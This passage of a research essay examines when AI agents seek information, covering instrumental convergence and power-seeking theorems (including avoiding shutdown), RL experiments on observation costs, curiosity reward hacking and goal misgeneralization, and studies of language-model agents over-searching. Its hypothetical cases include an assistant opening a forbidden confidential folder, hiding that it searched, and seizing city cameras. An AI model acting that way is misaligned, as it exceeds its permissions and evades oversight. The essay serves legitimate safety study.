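Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld analysed refusals of this kind in 2008. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring information can protect an agent from "dilation", in which an observation makes its probabilities less precise. Suppose a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias are both tossed. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. Once the agent learns whether the two coins landed the same way, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever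 the answer was.

Gathering information can hurt an ordinary expected-utility maximiser too, if other people find out and react. Suppose a sealed box is equally likely to be full or empty. A full box is worth 100 to its owner and 120 to a buyer, and an empty one is worth nothing to either. If neither has looked inside, they can trade at 55, and each expects to gain 5. If the buyer knows that the owner has looked, the buyer will refuse to trade, because the owner would accept 55 only for an empty box. The owner's expected return then falls from 55 to 50. The owner does best by looking while appearing not to have looked, which raises the expected return to 77.5, because the owner can keep a full box and sell an empty one.

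None of these exceptions offers much general protection against an AI agent that gathers too much information. Reinforcement learning ordinarily trains an agent to maximise its average reward, which gives it no special aversion to risk or to imprecise probabilities. And if only other people's reactions deter an agent from searching, it still has a reason to search when it can hide what it is doing.

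### From Good's theorem to instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. He called an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would help agents with many different final goals succeed in many different circumstances, so that a large share of intelligent agents can be expected to pursue it. Gaining information is often proposed as a convergent goal.

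Good's theorem supports this claim because its proof does not depend on what the utility function rewards. The theorem applies equally to an agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips. However, it guarantees only that free information does not make the agent worse off in expectation. Almost any goal gives an agent a use for some information, but which information is useful usually depends on the goal. For example, knowing a supplier's minimum price is very useful to an agent negotiating with that supplier but useless to one correcting a spelling mistake.

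*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes the argument. It represents an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow produces a "lottery", which gives every outcome a probability. In the paper's simplest definition of power, one position gives the agent more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available, plus others.

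Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its goals. The draw favours no outcome in advance and rules out no region of possible utility functions, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose a position with more power than one with less. The extra lotteries that the more powerful position offers can never lower the expected utility of the agent's best strategy. They raise it for some utility functions and for all sufficiently similar ones, so there is a positive probability that the agent strictly prefers more power. Agents to whom the extra lotteries make no difference choose at random, so more power is still the more likely choice overall.

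A stronger result holds when the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if the agent had more money or computing power. A random agent then chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

The same reasoning applies to free information. An agent that accepts it can still take any action it could have taken without it, by ignoring what it learned. Every lottery over outcomes that was available before is therefore still available, and there may be new ones, because the agent can also base its choice on what it learned.

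Suppose an agent has two buttons, and a coin has landed out of sight. If the coin shows heads, the first button produces outcome X and the second produces outcome Y. If it shows tails, the buttons work the other way round. Without looking at the coin, the agent can get only an even chance of X or Y. If it looks, it can get X for certain, Y for certain, or any mixture of the two. It cannot get a third outcome Z either way, so an agent that cares only about Z gains nothing by looking.

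Looking is worth half the difference between the agent's utilities for X and Y. Tarsney leaves exact probabilities for future research, but notes that they could be calculated if, for instance, the utility of each outcome were an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the button example, that assumption gives these results:

| Price of looking | Share of random agents that look |
|---|---|
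| 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0% |

A penalty for gathering information deters agents that care little whether they get X or Y, but not those with the most at stake. In Tarsney's model an agent cares only about outcomes, so a penalty deters it only by raising the chance of outcomes it dislikes. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals does not know which outcomes those are.

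Tarsney's main reservation is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Gathering information takes time, and most actions close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, while the other nine get 1/12 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth will prefer the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that wants just one of the ten will prefer the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 0.25 instead of 0.11.

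One report might reliably identify an agent's worst option, while another gives a weak hint about the best. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can predict which report it would prefer. A prediction is possible when one source contains everything in the other. Pettigrew explains that Janina Hosiasson's 1931 result covers this case. If both take the same resources to obtain, learning the temperatures in Baltimore and Boston is never worse than learning the temperature in Baltimore alone.

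### How far the objections reach information

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies an agent with random desires, but lets those desires range over every way the world might turn out. Such an agent is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

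The bias towards having more choices later gives some support to the claim about information. In the button example, an agent that looks has four possible plans, because it can assign either button to each result, while an agent that does not look has two. Suppose that how much the agent likes each complete history (how the coin landed, whether the agent looked, and which button it pressed) is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The agent then chooses to look about 58% of the time. In Tarsney's model, looking matters only for the outcomes it leads to, whereas here an agent may happen to dislike histories in which it looked.

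In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, Gallow describes a competing bias. Actions that open up more choices are part of more plans, but those plans tend to leave more to chance, and Gallow does not know which effect is usually stronger. Only the first effect is present in the button example, because every plan leads to two equally likely histories.

However, the 58% figure would be the same if the coin had no connection to the buttons. It reflects the number of plans available, so it is poor evidence that agents will seek useful information in particular.

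In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers from the claim that something would help with many goals that many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim "Goal Realization" and the second "Goal Pursuit", and argues that the inference needs its own defence because agents care about several things at once. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. The argument for existential risk needs a still stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", which says that many agents would pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

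Good's theorem establishes a version of Goal Realization for information. It does not establish Goal Pursuit, because an assistant might find the supplier's confidential price useful and still leave the folder closed out of concern for the supplier. It is even harder to show that gathering information would lead to catastrophe, since information about any one decision can never be worth more than perfect information about it. But an assistant with no scruples about the folder needs only a small benefit to open it, so Thorstad's objection about the degree of pursuit does not apply to this kind of unauthorised gathering.

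Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They model an agent and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states it could reach. For most rearrangements, the agent does at least as well by moving to states with more options. It therefore does at least as well by avoiding shutdown, which leaves it only one option.

Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. Either real agents would do so, in which case there is an easy way to make them harmless, or counting options is a poor way to predict what they will do. The same criticism applies to the 58% figure, but not to Good's theorem. Under that theorem, even a vast library has no value if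 nothing in it could change the agent's choice.

A further objection is that facts about rearranged values tell us little about an actual agent. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and does not put this down to luck, because upbringing made the opposite preference unlikely. Training could similarly make some preferences unlikely in an AI system. This counts against inferring an agent's behaviour from what an agent with random goals would probably do. Tarsney acknowledges this and does not assume that real AI agents will have anything like random goals. Good's theorem avoids the problem because it applies whatever the agent's goals are. How strongly a trained agent seeks information depends on what its training rewarded and penalised, and has to be determined by experiment.

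### Which information a given goal makes useful

The graphical test of Everitt and colleagues uses a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow between two variables means that one directly affects the other. An arrow into the agent's decision means that the agent sees that variable before it chooses. Suppose an agent must guess the content of a secret message, and someone has encrypted the message with a key:

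key → encrypted file ← message → utility ← decision

The utility depends on the message and on the agent's guess. To find out whether some variable X could be useful, add an arrow from X to the decision. Then examine every path between X and the part of the utility that the decision affects, ignoring the direction of the arrows and taking as known the decision itself and everything else the agent sees. A path is closed in either of these cases:

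- It runs through a known variable at which two arrowheads do not meet.
- It runs through a variable at which two arrowheads do meet, and neither that variable nor anything it affects is known.

If every path is closed, the agent has no use for X. In this example, its use for the key depends on what else it can see:

| What the agent already sees | Path from key to utility | Use for the key |
|---|---|---|
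| Nothing | Closed at the encrypted file | None |
| The encrypted file | Open | Possible |
| The encrypted file and the message | Closed at the message | None |

The key becomes useful to the agent when it sees the encrypted file and stops being useful once it sees the message. Some safety designs work similarly, by removing an agent's incentive to learn something.

An open path shows only that a variable could be useful. Suppose the message is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a correct guess is worth 1. The key is another random bit, and the encrypted file records only whether the two bits are the same. The path from the file to the utility is open, but an agent with only the file or only the key is still right half the time. With both, it is always right, so together they raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

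The test covers a single decision. An agent that can fetch the encrypted file later may have good reason to take the key now, even though the key alone would not improve its guess. The diagram shows this reason only if it includes the agent's later opportunities. Passwords and access credentials are useful for a great many goals because an agent can use them to reach whatever information its goal turns out to require.

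### An agent that keeps checking

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a modest goal would not limit how much information an agent seeks. His example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Once it has made them, it still cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly. It can always raise the probability of success slightly by counting again or building better instruments, and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

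Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that the remaining chance of error is one in a million. A check that removes half of that chance, by finding and correcting a mistake if there is one, is worth half a millionth. The next such check is worth a quarter of a millionth, and so on. Each check is worth something, so if checks are free the agent never stops. All the checks it could ever make are together worth only one millionth, so a tiny price is enough to end the process:

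| Price per check | Checks bought | Remaining chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches zero |
| One ten-billionth | 13 | About 1 in 8 billion |
| One billionth | 9 | About 1 in 500 million |
| One ten-millionth | 3 | 1 in 8 million |
| One millionth | 0 | 1 in a million |

In this example, the number of checks grows slowly as the stakes rise, because each check is worth half as much as the one before. If success were worth a billion instead of 1, an agent penalized one millionth per check would stop after 29 checks.

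Checking takes up time that most agents could use for something else. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who could either gather more evidence or make a sandwich. Bostrom's agent has already made its paperclips and has no other goal, so it has no other use for the time and materials it spends on checking. Any penalty for checking therefore has to be part of its objective.

A penalty for each check also doesn't limit the scope of a check. The agent could recount the paperclips in its own warehouse or take over every camera in the city to look for any it had missed. If both count as one check, it will choose whichever removes more doubt.

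## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

In a small simulated environment, a researcher can set an exact penalty for looking, train an agent from scratch and count how often it looks. The researcher can also reward looking, or reward something that requires a tool or key, and see what the agent learns to collect.

### Agents that pay to look

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent observes the result of every action without penalty. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020), the agent picks an action at each step, such as moving left, and also decides whether to measure the result. Training maximises the sum of rewards minus a fixed penalty for each measurement. When the agent does not measure, it estimates its position from a table of where each action has led before.

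In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each measurement. By the end of training, it averaged 10.5 measurements and 18.5 steps per attempt. In another test, a corridor of 11 positions, it took fewer than 30 attempts to replace all its measurements with estimates. Every action in these versions of the tests had a predictable effect, so an agent that had learned the rules could work out its position without measuring. The agent in Frozen Lake was therefore either measuring unnecessarily or still learning.

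Each of these environments had only one penalty for measuring. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) tried several in *Act-Then-Measure*, and also found a flaw in the earlier method, AMRL-Q. After each step, AMRL-Q updates its estimates for measuring and for not measuring with the same reward and the same next position, then subtracts the penalty from the estimate for measuring. The estimate for measuring always ends up lower, so the agent eventually stops measuring, however useful the information is. The falling number of measurements could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the agent had learned to skip unnecessary ones.

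The agent that Krale and colleagues built chooses its action first and then calculates a "measuring value":

MV = γ · Σ b′(s) · [ Q(s, best action in s) − Q(s, a*) ] − c

Here b′(s) is the probability of being in state s after the action, Q is the estimated future reward, a* is the best next action for an agent that has not measured, c is the reward deducted for measuring, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The formula subtracts c from the value of perfect information, and the agent measures if the result is zero or more.

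They tested it in an environment where the best policy is known. One action leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and a bad state with probability 0.2, and the agent cannot tell them apart without measuring. Going ahead returns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, but an agent that measures and finds it is in the bad state can go back and try again. Going ahead without measuring returns 0.8 on average. Measuring until the good state turns up takes 1.25 measurements on average and returns 1 − 1.25c, where c is the amount subtracted for each measurement, so measuring is better when c is below 0.16. The table gives the average number of measurements, with the return after these subtractions in brackets. "Observe-then-plan" is a 2021 method that measures at every step while it learns the environment and then computes a plan.

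| Price | Best policy | Act-then-measure | Observe-then-plan | AMRL-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 (0.94) | 1.34 (0.93) | 1.18 (0.94) | 0 (0.82) |
| 0.10 | 1.25 (0.88) | 1.14 (0.86) | 0 (0.81) | 0 (0.80) |
| 0.20 | 0 (0.80) | 0.16 (0.82) | 0 (0.79) | 0 (0.78) |

After adding the penalty for measuring back to the returns, we can see that the act-then-measure agent succeeded almost always at a penalty of 0.05, 97% of the time at 0.10 and 85% at 0.20. Every method stopped measuring at some penalties where measuring was still worthwhile. Krale and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned estimates could explain this, since the two policies return almost the same amount near the threshold.

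How often the act-then-measure agent measured depended on its need for information as well as on the penalty for measuring. On a small Frozen Lake with a penalty of 0.05 per measurement, the agent never measured when its moves were predictable, and it always reached the goal. When each move had an even chance of carrying it two squares instead of one, a basic version of the agent measured 2.65 times per attempt and had a return of 0.75 after penalties. AMRL-Q and observe-then-plan never measured under those conditions, and their returns were about 0.4.

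Rewarding an agent for not measuring can also lead it to skip checks it needs. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) trained neural networks on control games and gave them a bonus for not measuring. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, a step earned a reward of 1 with a measurement and 1.1 without. An agent that decided at every step whether to measure did so on 73% of steps, while one that chose how many times to repeat an action before measuring again did so on 44%. In several games, the first agent stopped measuring once it seemed to be on course to succeed. When it misjudged this in Pong, it generally lost the match.

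### When one of the readings is noise

In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) trained an agent to fertilise a simulated field of Dutch winter wheat. Each week for 47 weeks, it chose how much nitrogen to apply and which readings to take. Five readings, including leaf area and soil moisture, described the crop or soil, and a sixth was a random number. One unit of reward equalled one kilogram of wheat per hectare.

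| Price per reading | Times the agent took each real reading | Times it took the random number | Median yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 27 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 1.5 to 2.2 | 1.0 | 7.59 |
| 5 to 25, depending on the reading | 0.2 to 5.5 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| 60 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 6.63 |

When readings were free, the agent checked the random number in half the weeks, about as often as it checked the crop. This does not require a drive to gather information, because a free reading with no value does not change the agent's reward.

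With a measurement penalty of 10, about 0.1% of the harvest, the agent read the random number 96% less often. But it also took 89% to 94% fewer real readings, and the yield fell by 3%. When the penalties reflected the difficulty of each measurement, the agent relied mostly on the two with the lowest penalties, leaf area and soil moisture.

At a price of 60, the agent hardly measured at all and harvested less than the 7.30 tonnes that a fixed fertiliser schedule produced. It probably measured too little even at that price. The agent trained at a price of 10 took about 11 readings a year. At the higher price, the deduction for those readings would have been 0.64 tonnes, leaving about 6.95. This comparison of medians is rough, but it is consistent with the early stopping that Krale and colleagues found.

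Measuring can also cause delayed harm. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, consider a health app that can survey its users before deciding whether to send them a prompt to exercise. Frequent surveys tire people and may make later prompts less effective. The model has no separate penalty for a survey, so the agent has to learn about the harm from its effect on later rewards. It can do so only because the designer rewards exercise and tired users exercise less.

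Gao and colleagues also explain why an agent may keep measuring even as it gains experience. An agent measuring to learn a fixed fact, such as the average reward of an action, eventually knows enough to stop. But if the state keeps changing at random, even an agent that knows all the rules has to keep checking it. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers the wider class of problems where the agent's actions determine whether it receives an observation. Choosing whether to accept a penalty for an observation is the special case in which every action comes in two versions, one with an observation and one without.

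### Agents rewarded for surprise

Some training rewards information gathering directly. When rewards are very rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one, so designers often add a "curiosity" bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a network to predict what the agent would observe next and based the bonus on its errors:

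r = −log p( φ(x′) | x, a )

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, φ(x′) is a numerical summary of the next observation, and p is the probability the network assigned to that summary. In practice they used the squared prediction error, which is equivalent, apart from scale and a constant, if the errors are normally distributed with fixed variance. The bonus is almost zero for an outcome the network expected, so it normally fades as the agent gets to know a place.

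The bonus can be very useful. Agents trained on it alone, without seeing the score, outscored random play in 70% to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on φ. They learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room, agents without the bonus never found the goal, while agents with it usually learned to reach it every time.

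A bonus for surprise causes problems when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. Suppose a television shows one of 1,000 pictures at random whenever the agent changes the channel. Even a perfect predictor can give each picture a probability of only 1/1,000, so every change earns a bonus of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, forever. A corridor earns nothing once the agent knows it. Seeing the pictures doesn't help the agent reach its goal, but it still earns the bonus because the bonus depends only on how surprising they are.

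Burda and colleagues put this "noisy TV" in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The researchers had not noticed the effect in ordinary games and designed this maze to demonstrate it.

If the designer multiplies the surprise bonus by 0.01, as Burda and colleagues did in some Atari games, and the goal is worth 1, then 15 changes of channel on the television are worth more than reaching the goal, ignoring discounting. A penalty of 0.07 per change would cancel the bonus, but the designer would have to know that the television was the problem. Applying the same penalty to every new observation would also stop the agent from exploring any room that surprised it less than the television did. Watching the television is not wasteful by the agent's own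 objective, because training made surprise part of that objective.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. He proposed rewarding the agent for reducing its prediction error over time, which it cannot do with pure noise. Another approach rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely visited. Agents rewarded this way reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but counting visits is impractical when there are very many states.

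*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the curiosity bonus as an estimate of how much an observation adds to the value of information, and the noisy TV as a case where that estimate is wrong. An agent that watches the TV is reward hacking, or scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. The paper proposes rewarding changes in prediction error instead of its level. The agent then gains reward when it turns towards the TV and loses reward when it turns away, so it cannot keep earning reward by watching.

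### Keys without chests

An agent may also keep collecting something that was useful only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) placed an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

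In the test mazes, the agent routinely detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The detours lowered its return because later rewards counted for less.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent learned this partly because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did. In training, there was also always a chest for each key to open, so collecting every key was the right policy and the agent never needed to learn when it had enough.

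Like passwords or access rights, the keys have value only for what they open, and training can teach an agent to collect such means of access without teaching it when to stop. But a key in the maze gives the agent no information about the world, and no rule forbids taking it. A chest also uses up its key, whereas a password usually works again and may open something the agent has not yet found, so spare passwords can be useful in a way that the spare keys never were.

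The experiment shows that training can turn a means into a goal. It does not confirm the theory that capable agents gather resources because resources help with almost any goal, since an agent that planned correctly to open chests would have left the spare keys alone. The result also bears on whether a penalty for gathering information would work. The agent was no longer learning in the test mazes, so a new penalty for each key would have had no effect unless the agent could perceive the penalty and had learned to respond to it.

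More varied training might help. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisits the task of collecting keys to open chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that pursues only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours to collect spare keys. Regret is the gap between an agent's return on a level and the best possible return, and minimax-regret training tries to minimize the largest gap across levels. A few levels with spare keys might barely affect an agent's average return, but this training focuses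 on them because the gap is largest there.

### A price per unit of information

Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, brought rational inattention into RL by charging an agent for the mutual information between what it observes and what it does. Calculating that quantity exactly is usually impractical, so they estimate it as follows:

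1. Run the agent and record each observation together with the action it took.
2. Make false pairs by matching actions with observations from other moments.
3. Train a second network to tell the real pairs from the false ones.
4. Convert its confidence into an estimate of information, and subtract that amount times λ, the price per unit, from the agent's reward.

If half the pairs are real and the network gives a pair a probability d of being real, the estimate is log(d/(1 − d)). A probability of 0.8 gives 1.39 nats. If the agent's actions don't depend on its observations, the network cannot distinguish real pairs from false ones, so d is 0.5 and the charge is zero.

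The agent in these experiments is a manager who sets wages. In the simplest version, the manager decides how much to pay one worker for each level of output. As the penalty on mutual information increased, pay depended less on output and profits fell. Mu and colleagues compared this penalty with entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards an agent for acting more randomly. Entropy regularisation quickly produced pay schedules worse than paying nothing. The penalty on mutual information instead moved the manager towards paying nothing, which requires no information.

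A longer version has four workers whose abilities the manager cannot see. The manager observes hours and total output for free, but incurs a penalty for information about each worker's output and effort. The trained manager attended most to individual output at the start, when it had the most time left to use what it learned, and this early peak was higher in longer episodes. Raising the penalty for information about output also tended to reduce the manager's attention to effort, because effort is less informative about ability when output is uncertain.

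Attending to less information sometimes helped the manager. When information about effort became more expensive, workers put in more effort to appear able, but their wages hardly changed, so profits rose and the workers were worse off. A higher price for information about individual output would instead have lowered profits and raised the workers' average welfare.

In the longer version, the manager's network receives each observation in full and then adds noise to it. The penalty depends on how much information reaches the part of the network that sets wages, so it limits how much information the agent uses but not what it has access to.

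### How far small agents are a guide

Small environments are good for establishing cause and effect. Baja and colleagues could change the penalty for taking a reading from 0 to 10, retrain the agent ten times from different random starting points, and attribute the change in its behaviour to the penalty. Krale and colleagues could compare their agents with a policy they knew to be the best.

The numbers are hard to apply to an LLM agent. It has already learned from a vast amount of text and usually from many other tasks, so it may have search habits that no current reward explains. It might only read about a penalty for gathering information in its instructions, rather than train under one. It can also choose from a huge range of searches, files and questions, whereas the wheat agent had six readings, all accurate except one that was random by design.

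None of the small agents had to choose between a permitted source and a forbidden one. Their behaviour is evidence about wasteful gathering and about how training can make an agent value gathering information for its own sake. Testing whether an LLM agent would leave a useful but forbidden file unopened would require experiments that include such a file.

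## Experiments on when language-model agents stop searching

Some language-model agents keep querying a search tool after its results have stopped helping, while others settle for something on the first page of results when a much better option is on a later page.

### When a search tool stops working

Search tools often fail without an error message. When an index is out of date, for example, the agent still receives text, but the text doesn't help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* reproduces this with questions that require two facts. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, each a search of the library, a keyword lookup or a submitted answer. To make the tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from another question's library. The tool never worked in some runs and always worked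 in others. In the rest, it either recovered after one, two or three bad results or broke at the third result. As a result, giving up at once and persisting were each sometimes a mistake.

The researchers recorded the agent's judgments, beliefs and actions separately. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful. They discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the original agent. In another copy, they asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it kept searching and if it answered now. The agent then chose its next action in the original conversation.

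The researchers compared histories of the same length because long runs of useless results occur late. Otherwise, an agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to be responding to the evidence. They took the probability that an agent answered when it had judged every result so far useless, and subtracted the probability that it answered when it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. This difference is zero for an agent that stops based only on how many actions it has taken, and positive for one that stops because useless results have accumulated.

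The experiments covered four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to search. Wherever judgments were recorded, the agent called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching, usually until they ran out of actions. For all four open models, the same-step difference was slightly negative, so useless results did not make them more likely to stop.

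The models would often have done better to stop searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the researchers allowed it only to answer, it got 114 right, or 40%. The three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point, but at most 7% of the time when they continued, which also took about 2.5 more calls.

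Mistaken beliefs explain only part of this. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B reported that answering immediately was the better choice, but it answered at only 32 of them.

### Permission, budgets, prices and rules

The prompt in these runs left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents had no stated reason to hurry. The researchers then added information to the prompt or changed the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns of failure.

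| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 51.7 | – |
| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 | – |
| Permission, budget and a price per call | 32.6 | 31.7 | 45.8 | 57.5 | 66.3 |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | 20.6 | 26.7 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
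| Enforced stopping rule | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 | 61.1 |

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

All four open models scored higher when told their budget and that an unanswered question counted as wrong. But when the tool never worked, the three smallest models gave most of their answers on the last possible action. When they had 16 actions instead of 8, their typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and they made about twice as many calls without being right more often.

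Each search or lookup lost the agent 0.05 points, against 1 point gained for a correct answer. For the small models, this penalty should have made stopping an easy choice. After five useless results, continuing had at most a 7% chance of success, and the extra calls would have lost about 0.125 points, more than the agent could expect to gain. Answering at once was worth about 0.15 points. (These success rates come from runs without a penalty.) Yet the small models typically answered at the deadline. Among the four open models, adding the penalty to the stated budget changed the average number of calls by little more than 0.1 per question. By contrast, even a small penalty sharply reduced the number of readings taken by the wheat agent, which had trained under it.

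Claude Haiku 4.5 scored much higher when its prompt stated the deduction for each call, and it answered nearly every question even when the tool never worked. But the point at which it stopped still did not depend on how long the tool had been failing. Its score after deductions rose by almost the same amount as its accuracy, which implies that it saved only about 0.2 calls per question. The prompt that stated the deduction also stated the budget, and Haiku was not tested with the budget alone, so it may have improved because it knew the budget.

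In another condition, the prompt told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed this rule, and the other two did not follow it. Showing the small models a running count of the results they had judged useless did not make them stop based on that count either.

The harness could also enforce the rule by removing every action except answering once there had been five judgments of "useless" in a row. This raised the average success rates of the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points. When the tool never worked, Haiku's success rate rose from 0% to 38%. Doubling the budget did not change when agents typically stopped. Success rates also rose on 300 new questions, and the gains were larger on a fact-checking task, where a guess is right half the time.

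How well an enforced rule works depends on its threshold. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%, because it made the agent give up just before the tool started working again. For some models, a simple deadline worked as well as the rule or better. Qwen2.5-7B's main problem was answering too soon, which a rule against searching too long could not fix.

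### Questions that have no answer

Searching cannot answer some questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup if it has not taken place. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future or unsolved problems, some rest on a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?), and some leave out necessary context (what is the capital of Georgia?). The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar length and subject. An agent gets credit for answering the answerable questions correctly and for declining to answer the others.

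Researchers tested nine models with and without a search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the reported rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall, with its abstention rate dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often with search. Models without a search tool also answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions, so search did not create the problem.

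To measure the cost, Xie and colleagues calculate tokens per correct response, a token being a short piece of text:

TPC = Σ ( g + 0.25 · x + 500 · s ) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical commercial prices. This price is used only to compare systems, and the agent neither sees nor pays it. With search, the average doubled from 382 to 765.

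Some of that increase improved the answers. Clearer evidence of over-searching comes from a test in which the researchers raised the search limit for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining and its cost kept rising.

Six models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every relevant document retrieved for an unanswerable question indicated that it had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when every such document seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved, since people seldom write pages about questions with no known answer. Using a much noisier collection of documents raised the cost per correct response to 3.6 times its level with current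 Wikipedia.

Xie and colleagues tried four remedies on six of the models:

| Remedy | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Giving examples of abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Asking it first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
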